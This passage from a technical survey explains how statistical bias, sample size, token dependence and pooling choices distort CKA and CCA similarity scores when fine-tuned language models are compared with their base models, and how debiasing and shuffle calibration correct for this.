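Having only a few more inputs than units is not enough either, because two large subspaces of the same space have to overlap. *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* (2016) shows that if the two layers' widths add up to more than the number of inputs, the excess is the number of correlations that always equal 1. Centering the data removes one dimension, which adds one more such correlation. With 6,000 inputs and two layers of 4,096 units, 2,193 of the 4,096 correlations are exactly 1 whatever the data.

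With still more inputs, unrelated data no longer force any correlation to 1, but the average stays well above 0. Kornblith and colleagues write the mean squared correlation as the average share of squared length that remains when perpendicular unit vectors spanning one model's space are projected onto the other's. A random direction in n − 1 dimensions has, on average, a fraction p/(n − 1) of its squared length in any given p-dimensional subspace. So for two unrelated layers,

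mean squared correlation ≈ p/(n − 1)

For a layer of 4,096 units, the chance level is 0.41 with 10,000 inputs, and lowering it to 0.05 takes about 82,000 inputs. SVCCA needs fewer because it first drops low-variance directions. If it keeps 300 directions in each model, 300 replaces p in the formula, and the chance level with 10,000 inputs is 0.03.

### The chance level of linear CKA

CKA can still distinguish representations when there are fewer inputs than units, but the ordinary formula overestimates it on average. To see by how much, suppose the base and fine-tuned models' activations are independent and Gaussian, and their covariance matrices have the same eigenvalues. Let T be the sum of the eigenvalues and S the sum of their squares, so the effective dimension D is T²/S. The true CKA is 0 because no base unit covaries with any fine-tuned unit.

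The calculation uses each model's table of dot products between inputs:

1. Each table has n entries on its diagonal, where an input is paired with itself. Such an entry is the squared length of one input's activations, which averages T.
2. The other n(n − 1) entries average 0, and their squares average S.
3. The numerator of CKA is the sum of the products of matching entries. Away from the diagonal, these products cancel on average because the models are unrelated. On the diagonal, both entries are always positive, so the sum is about nT².
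4. The denominator is about the sum of the squared entries of one table, which is nT² + n²S.
5. Dividing the numerator and the denominator by nS gives the chance level:

CKA ≈ D/(n + D)

The calculation replaces the average of a ratio with the ratio of the averages, which is accurate when n and D are large. If the two models have different effective dimensions, the chance level is the geometric mean of the two models' values of D/(n + D).

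| Inputs (n) | Chance level, D = 4,096 | Chance level, D = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.995 | 0.71 |
| 150 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.005 |

The middle column shows the worst case for a layer of 4,096 units, where every direction has the same variance. Real layers are usually far from this. If one direction carries a fraction f of the variance, D can't exceed 1/f², so a single direction with half the variance limits D to 4, however wide the layer. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) found long runs of layers in large image networks where one direction accounted for most of the variance, but found no such direction in smaller networks. A researcher therefore has to measure D for the layer in question.

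To keep the chance level at or below 0.05, the number of inputs n must be at least 19 times the effective dimension D. An effective dimension of 50 therefore requires at least 950 inputs, while one of 4,096 requires about 78,000.

Small samples also make the effective dimension D look too small. With 200 inputs, a true value of 50 appears as about 40, and one of 4,096 as about 190, because n centered inputs can't vary in more than n − 1 directions. If the measured value is close to n − 1, the true value may be much larger.

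A researcher can still use the measured effective dimension to estimate the chance level of linear CKA from activations already on disk. Linear CKA is the same statistic as the RV coefficient, which statisticians have used since the 1970s. Josse and Holmes (2013), in *Tests of independence and Beyond*, give its average over all possible shufflings of one matrix's rows as the geometric mean of the two measured effective dimensions, divided by n − 1. For the Gaussian data above, this again comes to D/(n + D).

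### Do simulations agree?

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix of random numbers with random matrices that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. For independent columns of equal variance, D is the number of columns, so the formula predicts about 0.07 when the second matrix has 10 columns, 0.50 when it has 1,024 and 0.71 when it has 250,000.

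Murphy and colleagues plotted their results without printing the values, but the plots show ordinary CKA rising with the number of columns, as predicted. They say it reaches its maximum for unrelated data. According to the formula, a score near 1 requires both matrices to have many more columns than there are inputs, but one of theirs stayed at 1,024 columns.

Josse and Holmes describe a smaller simulation that can be used to check the formula. For 20 inputs and two unrelated matrices of 100 columns each, the RV coefficient was about 0.85, and the formula gives 0.83. For increasingly related matrices, the coefficient rose only to 0.99, so the whole range from no relationship to a very strong one took up the top seventh of the scale.

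### A fine-tuned model looks closer to its base

A base model and its fine-tuned version are never unrelated, but the same error affects their score. Let c be the true CKA, and suppose the two models have the same effective dimension. The products away from the diagonal now average c times S instead of 0. The numerator becomes nT² + n²cS, and the score is

CKA ≈ c + (1 − c) × D/(n + D)

The distance of the score from 1 is multiplied by n/(n + D), where n is the number of inputs and D is the effective dimension. With 200 inputs and an effective dimension of 50, the distance shrinks by a fifth. If the effective dimension is 200, it shrinks by half.

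*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that if every direction has equal variance and the number of inputs n stays fixed while the width grows, CKA approaches 1 for any true value above 0.

Because the error depends on D, it can also create false differences between layers. In this made-up example, fine-tuning changed the later layer more:

| Layer | Effective dimension | True CKA | Score with 200 inputs | Score with 2,000 inputs |
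|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Late | 200 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

With 200 inputs, the late layer looks less changed than the early one. Comparisons between models with different effective dimensions, or between two sets of probe inputs, can go wrong in the same way.

This matters for Runwal and colleagues' results, which used only 200 texts from each source. Assuming they used the ordinary formula and D was 50 on both sets, Granite's scores of 0.63 on math and 0.89 on Wikipedia would have true values of about 0.54 and 0.86. Varied text probably has a higher effective dimension than short word problems, which would inflate the Wikipedia score more. But D on Wikipedia would have to be at least 470 for this to explain the whole gap, so sampling error is more likely to have changed the gap's size than to have created it.

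The finding that reinforcement learning hardly changed CKA is safer, because even with an effective dimension of 4,096, the lowest score of 0.9993 would correspond to a true value of about 0.985.

The error matters for model fingerprinting, which is used to determine whether one language model was built from another. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) points out that the existing method REEF computes CKA from only 200 samples. With so few samples, two independently trained models with high effective dimensions could look like a base model and its fine-tuned copy.

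### Removing the self-pairs

Since the whole chance level comes from inputs paired with themselves, the remedy is to leave those pairs out. Debiased CKA does this with an estimator that Song and colleagues published in 2012. Let K and L be the two tables of dot products with their diagonals set to zero, and let 1 stand for a column of n ones. The estimator is

H(K, L) = [tr(KL) + (1ᵀK1)(1ᵀL1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀKL1) / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

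The first term, tr(KL), adds up the products of matching entries. The other two do the work of centering without bringing the self-pairs back in. Debiased CKA is then

H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) × H(L, L))

The method divides by n − 3, so it needs at least four inputs and doesn't work for the three-sentence example. It can also give scores slightly below 0, which mean there is no sign of similarity.

H is unbiased, meaning correct on average, for any number of inputs, and Nguyen and colleagues used this to save memory. They split the images into batches of 256, computed the three H values for each batch, averaged each value over all the batches, and then divided to get the CKA score. The result converges to the score computed on the whole dataset. Averaging the batches' CKA scores would not guarantee this, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased.

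Murphy and colleagues tested the correction on real data by comparing two image networks with brain scans of three people who had viewed 720 images. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher when each scan was matched with the right image than when the scans were shuffled. Debiased CKA was about 0 for shuffled scans and slightly positive for matched ones. Only debiased CKA recovered a pattern known from earlier research, in which early visual areas resemble the networks' early layers and later visual areas resemble their later layers.

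Debiasing removes the systematic error but not the random variation between samples, so a large sample still helps. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) uses both a debiased score and a large sample, with 25,000 inputs for layers of 1,024 and 2,048 units. After shuffling, the debiased score was at most 0.00054.

Xiong and colleagues propose a distance that avoids the division altogether. The squared centered kernel distance (CKD) is the average squared difference between matching entries of the two centered tables. In the notation above, its estimate is

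H(K, K) + H(L, L) − 2H(K, L)

This is unbiased if the researcher has recorded every unit. Its error shrinks as the two representations become more alike, which suits a comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning. But CKD has no fixed scale. Doubling all of a model's activations changes the distance, so values from different layers are hard to compare.

### When some units are missing

Debiased CKA corrects for the number of inputs, but not for the number of units. Murphy and colleagues treated its score of 0 for random matrices of any width as evidence that width no longer mattered. Chun and colleagues object that this holds only when the true similarity is 0. If a researcher records a random sample of Q units from each model, and the units have equal variance, the expected score is about

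c / (1 + (D − 1)/Q)

where D is the effective dimension of the full representation. For two perfectly matching representations with D = 300 and Q = 200, the score is 0.40 instead of 1, and more inputs don't help. Chun and colleagues confirmed the formula in simulations. They also compared separate groups of electrodes in the same region of a monkey's brain, where the true score should be 1. Debiased CKA was far too low, even with 2,000 images. Their own estimator, which also skips pairs in which a unit meets itself, came close to 1.

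Fine-tuning studies normally avoid this problem by keeping every unit, but it could arise if someone stored only 200 random units out of 4,096 to save disk space. If the randomly chosen units differed between models, even two identical models could score 0.40. Keeping the same 200 units in both would give identical models a score of 1, but Chun and colleagues show that the numerator is then biased as well, so scores for models that differ would still be unreliable.

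### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Debiased CKA relies on a formula specific to CKA. Gröger and colleagues describe a correction that works for any similarity score with a known maximum:

1. Compute the score s with the rows of the two matrices correctly matched.
2. Shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that each input's activations in one model sit beside a random input's activations in the other, and compute the score again. Do this at least 200 times.
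3. Put the real score and the shuffled scores in order, and find the value τ at the 95th percentile.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative.

For example, a score of 0.90 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.80. When the assumptions hold, this rescaling recovers the true CKA, c, because rearranging the formula for the inflated score, s, gives c = (s − b)/(1 − b), where b is the chance level. Using the 95th percentile instead of the average makes the result slightly stricter. In simulations with 1,024 inputs, the calibrated scores closely matched debiased CKA.

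Gröger and colleagues used the method to retest the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable. One piece of evidence was that better language models were more similar to vision models. The researchers compared 204 pairs of language and vision models on 1,024 images with matching text. Some layers had a width eight times the number of inputs. For each pair of models, they took the highest similarity score over all combinations of layers, as the original study had done.

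They also calibrated this step, because deeper models offer more combinations and so tend to have a higher maximum score by chance. They applied each shuffle to all layers at once and recorded the highest shuffled score. The table shows the correlation, across the pairs, between similarity and the language model's capability.

| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
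| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Shared nearest neighbors | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The last row uses the share of each input's ten nearest neighbors that the two models have in common. Its chance level is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, whatever the width of the layers, so the calibration had little to remove. Gröger and colleagues conclude that capable models increasingly agree about which inputs are close neighbors, but not about the overall arrangement of the inputs. Their claim that the trend in CKA disappears fits debiased CKA well but is a little strong for linear CKA, where a correlation of 0.45 remained.

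Debiased CKA had a correlation of 0.65 before calibration, probably because debiasing corrects each score separately and doesn't correct for the bias from picking the highest one. A study of fine-tuning normally compares each layer only with its own earlier version, which avoids much of this problem. But a researcher who reports only the most changed of 40 layers has a similar problem, because chance alone will make the lowest of 40 scores somewhat too low.

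The shuffled scores also give a p-value, the probability of a score at least this high if the two models were unrelated. For a model and its fine-tuned copy, the p-value will almost always be tiny, and it doesn't measure how much fine-tuning changed the model. Shuffling can't correct for an unrepresentative sample, as Xiong and colleagues point out. It also doesn't remove similarity that comes from the structure of the inputs.

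### Tokens from one document are not independent

All the formulas above assume that the rows are independent. Recording 100 tokens from each of 50 documents gives 5,000 rows, but they are not independent, because tokens from the same document share a topic and a style, and in a language model the activations for later tokens depend on earlier tokens. Two tokens from one document therefore behave partly like an input paired with itself. The dot product of their activations tends to be positive in both models, even if the models are otherwise unrelated.

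A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a fraction w of the variance in the activations comes from differences between documents and the rest from differences between tokens within a document, with the same covariance pattern for both. If each document contributes m tokens, the n rows produce about the same chance level as

n / (1 + (m − 1)w²)

independent inputs. For 50 documents with 100 tokens each and w = 0.5, the 5,000 rows are worth about 194. With an effective dimension of 50, the chance level of ordinary CKA is 0.20, when 5,000 independent inputs would have brought it down to 0.01.

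Debiased CKA hardly helps, because it removes the 5,000 pairs that match a token with itself but keeps the 495,000 ordered pairs of different tokens from the same document. Its chance level is therefore also about 0.20.

Ordinary shuffling also fails, because it scatters each document's tokens and destroys the grouping that raised the score. The shuffled scores would be close to 0.01, so the calibration would remove almost nothing. For grouped data, Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles that preserve the groups. Here that means swapping whole documents, so that all 100 tokens of one document are paired with all 100 tokens of another. This is simplest when every document contributes the same number of tokens.

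Collecting more documents and taking fewer tokens from each works better still. In this example, one token from each of 1,000 documents gives a chance level of 0.05, a quarter of the level for the 5,000 rows from 50 documents.

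## Does it matter which tokens are read and how they are pooled?

Taking one token from each document avoids the problem of related rows, but the researcher still has to decide which token to take. A 100-token text has 100 possible rows at each layer, and the researcher can also average any of them. Depending on this choice, fine-tuning can seem to have changed almost everything or almost nothing.

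### Four common rules

Most researchers use one of four rules:

- Read the CLS token. BERT and similar models, called encoders, place this marker at the start of every text, and a classifier built on such a model usually bases its answer on this position alone.
- Read the last token. In models that write text from left to right, called decoders, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The last token is therefore the only one that can reflect the whole text.
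- Average over all the tokens in the text.
- Keep every token, or a random sample of tokens, as separate rows. The score then compares individual words in context, with no summary of the text.

*Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) used the CLS token for encoders and the last token for decoders, because the models make their predictions from those positions. Runwal and colleagues averaged over tokens, as did *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026). Li and colleagues computed CKA on token-level activations, and Merchant and colleagues sampled tokens at random.

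Two of these rules can disagree badly. Suppose, for example, that each token's activations have two parts. One part reflects the topic, is the same for every token in a text, and has a variance of 1 in each of 50 directions. The other part reflects the particular word and has a variance of 4 in each of 50 other directions. Averaging over 100 tokens leaves the topic part unchanged but divides the variance of the word part by 100, to 0.04 in each direction.

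If fine-tuning keeps one part and replaces the other with unrelated activations of the same variance, CKA equals the squared variance of the kept part divided by the sum of both parts' squared variances.

| What fine-tuning replaced | CKA, every token as a row | CKA, average over 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The topic part | 0.94 | 0.002 |
| The word part | 0.06 | 0.998 |

All four scores are correct. A researcher needs the average to study what the model represents about whole texts, and separate rows to study individual words.

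### When the training loss depends on one position

Fine-tuning an encoder as a classifier may change activations at the CLS position more than at other positions. The classifier uses only the CLS output of the last layer, so the outputs at other positions receive no error signal. Because that layer's feed-forward weights process each position separately, gradient descent updates them using only CLS activations. The update most strongly affects inputs similar to those activations, which are likely to be the CLS activations of other texts.

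The contrast should be weaker in earlier layers. Attention there still passes information from the other tokens to the CLS position, so the error signals reach those tokens too. Training a decoder to predict the next word is also different, because the loss usually covers many positions.

Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, compared only the activations of the CLS token. They fine-tuned three encoders (RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA) on 12 language tasks and computed CKA on each task's validation examples. In RoBERTa and ALBERT, the later layers of the fine-tuned models were largely dissimilar to every layer of the base model. These later layers were very similar to one another, which suggested that the last few added little. The researchers tested this by passing the CLS activations from an earlier layer straight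 to the classifier. A RoBERTa model that classified reviews scored 95.5 with its top four layers removed, compared with 96.1 for the full model.

Merchant and colleagues used random tokens and found much less change. Near the top of BERT, the similarity before and after fine-tuning on MNLI, one of Phang and colleagues' 12 tasks, was 0.84. The choice of tokens may explain part of the difference, but the two studies also used different models, scores and texts. Phang and colleagues report results only for CLS, so we can't tell from them whether it changed more than the other positions.

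### A reversed conclusion about languages

A change in pooling helped reverse a published conclusion about multilingual BERT. Singh and colleagues reported in 2019 that sentences and their translations became less similar in higher layers, which suggested that the model kept its languages apart. Muller and colleagues reported in 2021 that the translations became more similar to the originals. Singh's group used the CLS token and measured similarity with PWCCA, while Muller's group averaged over tokens and used CKA.

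In *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs*, Del and Fishel (2021) reran both analyses on the same data. They paired English with Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, Polish and French, with 10,000 sentence pairs per language, and tried every combination of pooling rule and score.

| Pooling | PWCCA | CKA | SVCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | Languages diverge | Languages converge | Languages converge |
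| Average over tokens | Languages converge, less clearly | Languages converge | Languages converge |

The divergence appeared in only one of the six combinations, the one Singh and colleagues used. Changing just the pooling or just the score made it disappear.

Del and Fishel then checked how much information the CLS vector carries about a sentence. In the first five layers, the CLS vectors of two random sentences had a cosine close to 1, as did those of a sentence and its translation. The researchers also searched the 10,000 sentences in the other language for the vector closest to each English sentence's. With CLS vectors from those early layers, the closest match was almost never the translation. CLS vectors from later layers did better, but averaged token vectors were still about 30 percentage points more accurate. Del and Fishel conclude that CLS is a poor summary of a sentence except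 at the last layer. This doesn't explain why the divergence appeared only with PWCCA.

All of these comparisons are between languages within one model, with no fine-tuning in between, so they don't show that pooling has reversed a conclusion about fine-tuning. But they are a good reason to distrust CLS-based scores from the lower layers of an encoder in any comparison.

### When every text has the same token

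The CLS vector contains no information about the text at the input to an encoder's first layer, because the model looks it up in a table and gets the same vector for every text.

Ogawa and colleagues encountered this when they used CKA to choose which layers to fine-tune with LoRA. Before fine-tuning, they compared each layer's input and output activations and selected the layers with the lowest similarity. RoBERTa's first layer always scored near zero, so this method would have ranked it as the most important layer for every task.

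They traced the score to the centering step, which subtracts the average vector from each vector. When all the vectors are identical, this leaves only zeros. The numerator and denominator of CKA are then both 0, so the score is undefined, but their calculation returned a value near 0. They excluded the first layer from the selection. Including it changed the model's results on the tasks by less than 0.2 percentage points on average.

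The same thing can happen in a before-and-after comparison. If fine-tuning did not change the lookup table, both models have the same CLS vector at this point, and a calculation that returns 0 would wrongly suggest that everything had changed.

In decoders, the problem can extend to every layer. Many decoders start each text with the same marker token, which can't attend to any later token. Its activations at each layer are therefore the same for every text, so CKA at that position is undefined.

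### Averages depend on length

Averaging over tokens avoids the undefined score, but it makes some results depend on the length of the text. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derived this for the cosine between two texts in one model. They assume that each token's activations consist of a vector μ, which all tokens share, plus independent random variation with variance σ² in each of d units. The derivation has four steps:

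1. Averaging over n tokens keeps μ but reduces the variance of the random part to σ²/n per unit.
2. The squared length of the average is therefore about ‖μ‖² + σ²d/n.
3. The random parts of two unrelated texts are nearly perpendicular to μ and to each other, so the dot product of the two averages is about ‖μ‖².
4. Dividing by the two lengths gives the cosine for texts of m and n tokens, where ρ = σ²d/‖μ‖²:

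cosine ≈ 1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n))

The cosine rises with the length of either text, even though the texts have nothing in common.

In a before-and-after comparison, both models process the same text, so the two lengths always match. But task inputs and general inputs may have different lengths, and this can distort the comparison between them. Suppose fine-tuning adds an unrelated random change to every token, as large as the token's own random variation. The cosine between the text's average before and after is then

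cosine ≈ √((1 + ρ/n) / (1 + 2ρ/n))

Mitra and Kumar's simulation used 4,096 units, σ = 1 and a shared vector of length 10, which makes ρ about 41. With that value, the two formulas give:

| Tokens per text | Two unrelated texts, one model | Same text before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

A researcher comparing short math problems with long Wikipedia passages could conclude that fine-tuning changed the network more on the math problems, even though the change per token was the same.

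Mitra and Kumar found a strong link between length and similarity in real models. They took 164 programming problems, each solved in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, and measured how similar the Python version was to the others in four code models. The length ratio alone explained between 52% and 75% of the variation. In Mistral-7B, a general language model, it explained 23% of the variation in similarity between English sentences and their French translations, and 33% for German translations.

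Their formula doesn't support all of their interpretation. They argue that Python looked close to the other languages because its versions were shorter, but the formula gives shorter texts a lower cosine. They also expect length to matter most when the shared vector dominates, but under the formula the cosine is then close to 1 at any length.

They recommend CKA as a measure that doesn't depend on length. When they switched to it for CodeLlama-7B, one of the code models, the variation explained by length and two other factors fell from 72% to 13%, and the relationship with length reversed. For Mistral, length explained less than 1%, but this is weak evidence because the CKA scores averaged 0.9997, with almost no variation to explain. Sentence pairs could qualify with as few as three words in common, and so few rows push CKA toward 1.

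They computed CKA on separate tokens, so they changed the pooling as well as the score. Their results therefore don't show that CKA on token averages is independent of text length. Centering removes μ, but the random part of a 10-token average still has ten times the variance of a 100-token average. Under their assumptions, short texts would have much more influence on the score.

### Averaging the text that a model writes

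Whether averaging gives a better summary than the last token may depend on whether the model generated the tokens itself. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave the decoder Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions and asked it to imagine each scene. They recorded the final layer's activations for the 128 tokens it generated in response, and used debiased CKA to compare them with an image model's representations of the captioned pictures.

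The average over the generated tokens matched the pictures better than any single token did, including the last. The average over the prompt tokens was no better than the best single tokens near the prompt's end, which makes sense because early prompt tokens can't include information from later ones. The average over generated tokens scored 0.410, compared with 0.184 for the prompt.

The improvement disappeared when the researchers shuffled which captions went with which pictures, so it was not just a side effect of averaging away noise.

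This experiment measures how well one model's activations match pictures, so it can't show which rule best detects fine-tuning. But it suggests that reading activations only from prompts may miss much of what a model represents. If activations are read from generated text, a base model and its fine-tuned version will usually produce different answers, so their activations will differ partly because of the words and partly because of the weights. Running one fixed answer through both models removes the difference in wording, but at least one of them then has to process text it didn't generate. This also affected the results in Wang, Isola and Cheung's experiments. When Qwen3 processed text from a weaker model, averaging over more tokens improved the match at first and then made it worse.

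### First tokens with extreme activations

If every token is a separate row, a few tokens with enormous activations can determine the score. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that the largest activation in a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. At most four of about 40,000 activations were this extreme. They always occurred in the same two units, at the first token and at the first period or line break.

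The extreme values hardly depended on the text. Replacing them with their averages did not hurt the model's performance, but setting them to zero ruined it, so they seem to work as constants that the model needs.

To see what this does to CKA, suppose that a fraction f of the rows are first tokens, and that all first tokens share one vector in a direction the other tokens don't use. Let this vector be L times as long as a typical activation of the other tokens after centering, and let D be the effective dimension of those other tokens. Now suppose fine-tuning replaces the activations of every other token with unrelated ones. With enough texts,

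CKA = 1 / (1 + 1/(f²L⁴D))

For texts of 100 tokens and an effective dimension of 100, the scores are:

| Length of the first token's vector, relative to other tokens (L) | CKA |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.999999 |

The score would be just as high even if fine-tuning turned the extreme vector in a new direction, because both models would still separate first tokens from all the others. A few dominant images raise CKA in large image networks in a similar way, and *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) traces this effect to the single direction with the most variance.

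Extreme tokens could also distort comparisons between layers. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that the first token's vector is typically more than 1,000 times as long as the others in the middle layers, but less than 10 times as long near the end of the network. Token-level CKA could therefore stay near 1 in the middle layers and fall in the last ones, even if fine-tuning changed ordinary tokens equally in both.

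Li and colleagues found the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers. If their rows included first tokens, those tokens may have contributed to this result. First tokens probably don't fully explain late changes in general, because Merchant and colleagues also found evidence of change in the upper layers of BERT through freezing experiments, which didn't use a similarity score.

Averaging over tokens reduces the first token's influence but doesn't remove it. If the first token's vector is 1,000 times as long as the others, its contribution to a 100-token average is still 10 times as long as a typical token's vector. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) got cosines of about 1.000 for almost any two words, including random pairs, until he left out the first position. CKA's centering removes this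 contribution if all the texts have the same length. Otherwise, the contribution is larger in shorter texts, which gives both models the same strong pattern and raises the CKA score.

Most recent models still have tokens with extreme activations. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, tested 24 models, and 20 had activations that were both above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median for the same token. The peaks ranged from under 1,000 in the Qwen3.5 models to about 700,000 in Gemma 3 27B. The researchers also compared three Qwen2.5 models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning mainly reduced the peaks in late layers. A change in a token-level score could therefore come largely from the extreme tokens.

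Leaving out the start marker may not remove every extreme activation. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports that when the marker was swapped with the 16th token, both the marker and the new first token attracted an unusually large share of attention, which normally accompanies extreme activations. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found extreme activations at the first token in Qwen3-4B, which has no start marker. These activations had nearly the same direction for every text. Some models also have extreme activations at periods or common words, so checking the length of every token's vector is safer than automatically dropping one position.

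### Pooling on a single before-and-after pair

No published study seems to have applied several pooling rules to one base language model and its fine-tuned version while keeping the texts and the score fixed.

*VLA-Trace* (2026) comes closest to testing this, in models that control robots. It compares two versions of a model using separate CKA scores for image tokens, text tokens and both together. The scores differ in which tokens are averaged, but none uses another pooling method.

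*Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) compares pooling rules using Llama-3.2-3B on two classification tasks. Using the last token and averaging over tokens gave similar accuracy, with each slightly ahead on one task, while using a newly added CLS token did much worse. But each rule was applied during training and so produced a different fine-tuned model, and the study measured accuracy, not similarity to the base model.

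The missing experiment would cost little, because running each text once through both models provides the activations for every rule.

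## Which comparisons survive a change of inputs, and how should a study be designed?

The choice of texts, the number of texts and the pooling rule can each change a similarity score a lot. An absolute claim, such as "CKA after fine-tuning is 0.9", therefore holds only for the inputs and pooling rule used to compute it. A ranking, such as "model A changed more than model B", holds as long as the order of the scores stays the same. For example, if switching from Wikipedia to math problems lowers both models' scores by 0.2, the ranking doesn't change.

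Rankings tend to change less than absolute scores when the inputs change. But most of the evidence comes from separately trained networks, and the few results on fine-tuned models are less reassuring.

### Rankings of separately trained models

Brown, Shapiro and colleagues (2024), in *Wild Comparisons*, tested how similarity scores change when the probe inputs come from outside the training distribution, or from a small part of it, such as a single class. They used CKA and Procrustes distance, which measures how far apart two sets of activations remain after the best possible rotation. The scores changed with the inputs, but relative statements, such as whether model A is more similar to model B than model C is, changed little "for reasonable datasets". To rely on this result, a researcher needs to know in advance which datasets are reasonable.

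Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, ran a much larger test, with 64 vision models and 23 image datasets. On each dataset, they computed linear CKA for every pair of models, which gives 2,016 scores. They then correlated these scores between every pair of datasets. The average Pearson correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124.

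To see what this means for a ranking, note that "A changed more than B" compares two pairs of networks: the base model with A, and the base model with B. If scores are roughly normally distributed and the correlation between two datasets is ρ, two randomly chosen pairs have the same order on both datasets with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

For ρ = 0.756, two scores keep their order 77% of the time, so a change of dataset reverses nearly one pair in four. A reversal is less likely when the gap between the scores is larger. If two scores on the first dataset differ by a tenth of the standard deviation of all the scores, their order holds on the second dataset only 53% of the time. For a gap of one standard deviation it holds 79% of the time, and for two standard deviations 95%.

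Consistency also depended on how the models were trained, but little on their architecture. It was highest for self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and lowest when one model had learned from labeled images and the other from images paired with text. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie a model's features to particular categories, so the features carry over poorly to images without those categories. They also suggest that the difference may arise because they usually took the self-supervised models' features from a layer further removed from the task.

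Rankings carried over well between image datasets of everyday objects, but poorly to medical images and photos of aircraft. Some pairs of models trained on labels looked similar on photos of pets but dissimilar on ImageNet.

Similarities between language models may be less consistent across datasets. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) compares a small group of models on Winogrande, a set of common-sense puzzles, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The average rank correlation between the two patterns of similarity was 0.34, which corresponds to ranking any two similarities in the same order about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On the puzzles, GPT-J was about as similar to the other models as they were to one another, but on code it was markedly less similar.

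Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, asked whether language models with similar activations cooperate better in games. They scored 276 pairings of 23 models, using linear CKA on the last token, on four sets of text:

- 1,000 passages from WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles
- 1,319 math word problems from GSM8K
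- 1,000 harder problems from MATH
- 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common false beliefs

The similarity scores on GSM8K and WikiText agreed relatively poorly, though Potter and colleagues plotted the correlations without discussing their values. Their main conclusion, that more similar models cooperated better, held in all four games whichever text was used.

The size of the effect is less certain. In a game about dividing a dollar, an increase in CKA from 0 to 1 predicted 30% higher earnings when CKA was computed on WikiText, but only 14% to 16% when it was computed on the other input sets. Potter and colleagues found no difference in effect size between the sets, but the estimates differ by about a factor of two, so they only weakly support a specific number.

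### Why fine-tuned models are a harder case

Separately built models differ a lot. Potter and colleagues' scores on WikiText ranged from 0.106 to 0.92. But several fine-tuned copies of one model might all score between 0.90 and 0.99 against their base, and a change of inputs can more easily reverse the order of scores that are close together.

Suppose each score is the sum of a part that depends on the pair of models, with standard deviation t across pairs, and a part that depends on the dataset, with standard deviation u. The correlation between datasets is then t² / (t² + u²). With t = 0.15 and u = 0.085, it is about 0.76, close to Ciernik and colleagues' average. For fine-tuned copies with t = 0.03, it drops to 0.11 if u stays the same, but only to 0.69 if u shrinks to 0.02.

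Ciernik and colleagues found that similarity varied least between datasets for pairs of models whose average similarity was very high or very low, which suggests that u is smaller when similarity is near 1. But Granite's score depended heavily on the inputs, so u can be large for a before-and-after pair.

A bigger problem is that fine-tuning changes a model more on some inputs than on others. If one copy of a model is fine-tuned on pharmacy leaflets and another on contracts, the first will probably look more changed on leaflets and the second on contracts. Both rankings are correct, and more data of either kind won't make them agree.

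In Runwal and colleagues' results, the model that looked more changed depended on the input data. At each model's most changed layer, Granite looked more changed than LLaMA on math problems (0.63 against 0.78, where lower means more change) but less changed on web text (0.89 against 0.71).

Wu provides a cleaner comparison because all the fine-tuned models started from the same base. Wu tested the memory table, the single LoRA adapter, and a third method that trains a new adapter for each task and merges it into the weights before the next task. The results table gives the size of the change in the activations after all seven tasks, relative to their original size.

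| Training method | General math inputs | General code inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Memory table only | 26% | 15% |
| New adapter for each task, then merged | 64% | 35% |
| One adapter for all tasks | 97% | 39% |

The ranking is the same for math and code. It breaks down on inputs from the seven tasks themselves, where the memory table drifted about as much as the single adapter. (Wu measured this drift from the moment the model had just learned each task, so the starting point differs as well as the inputs.)

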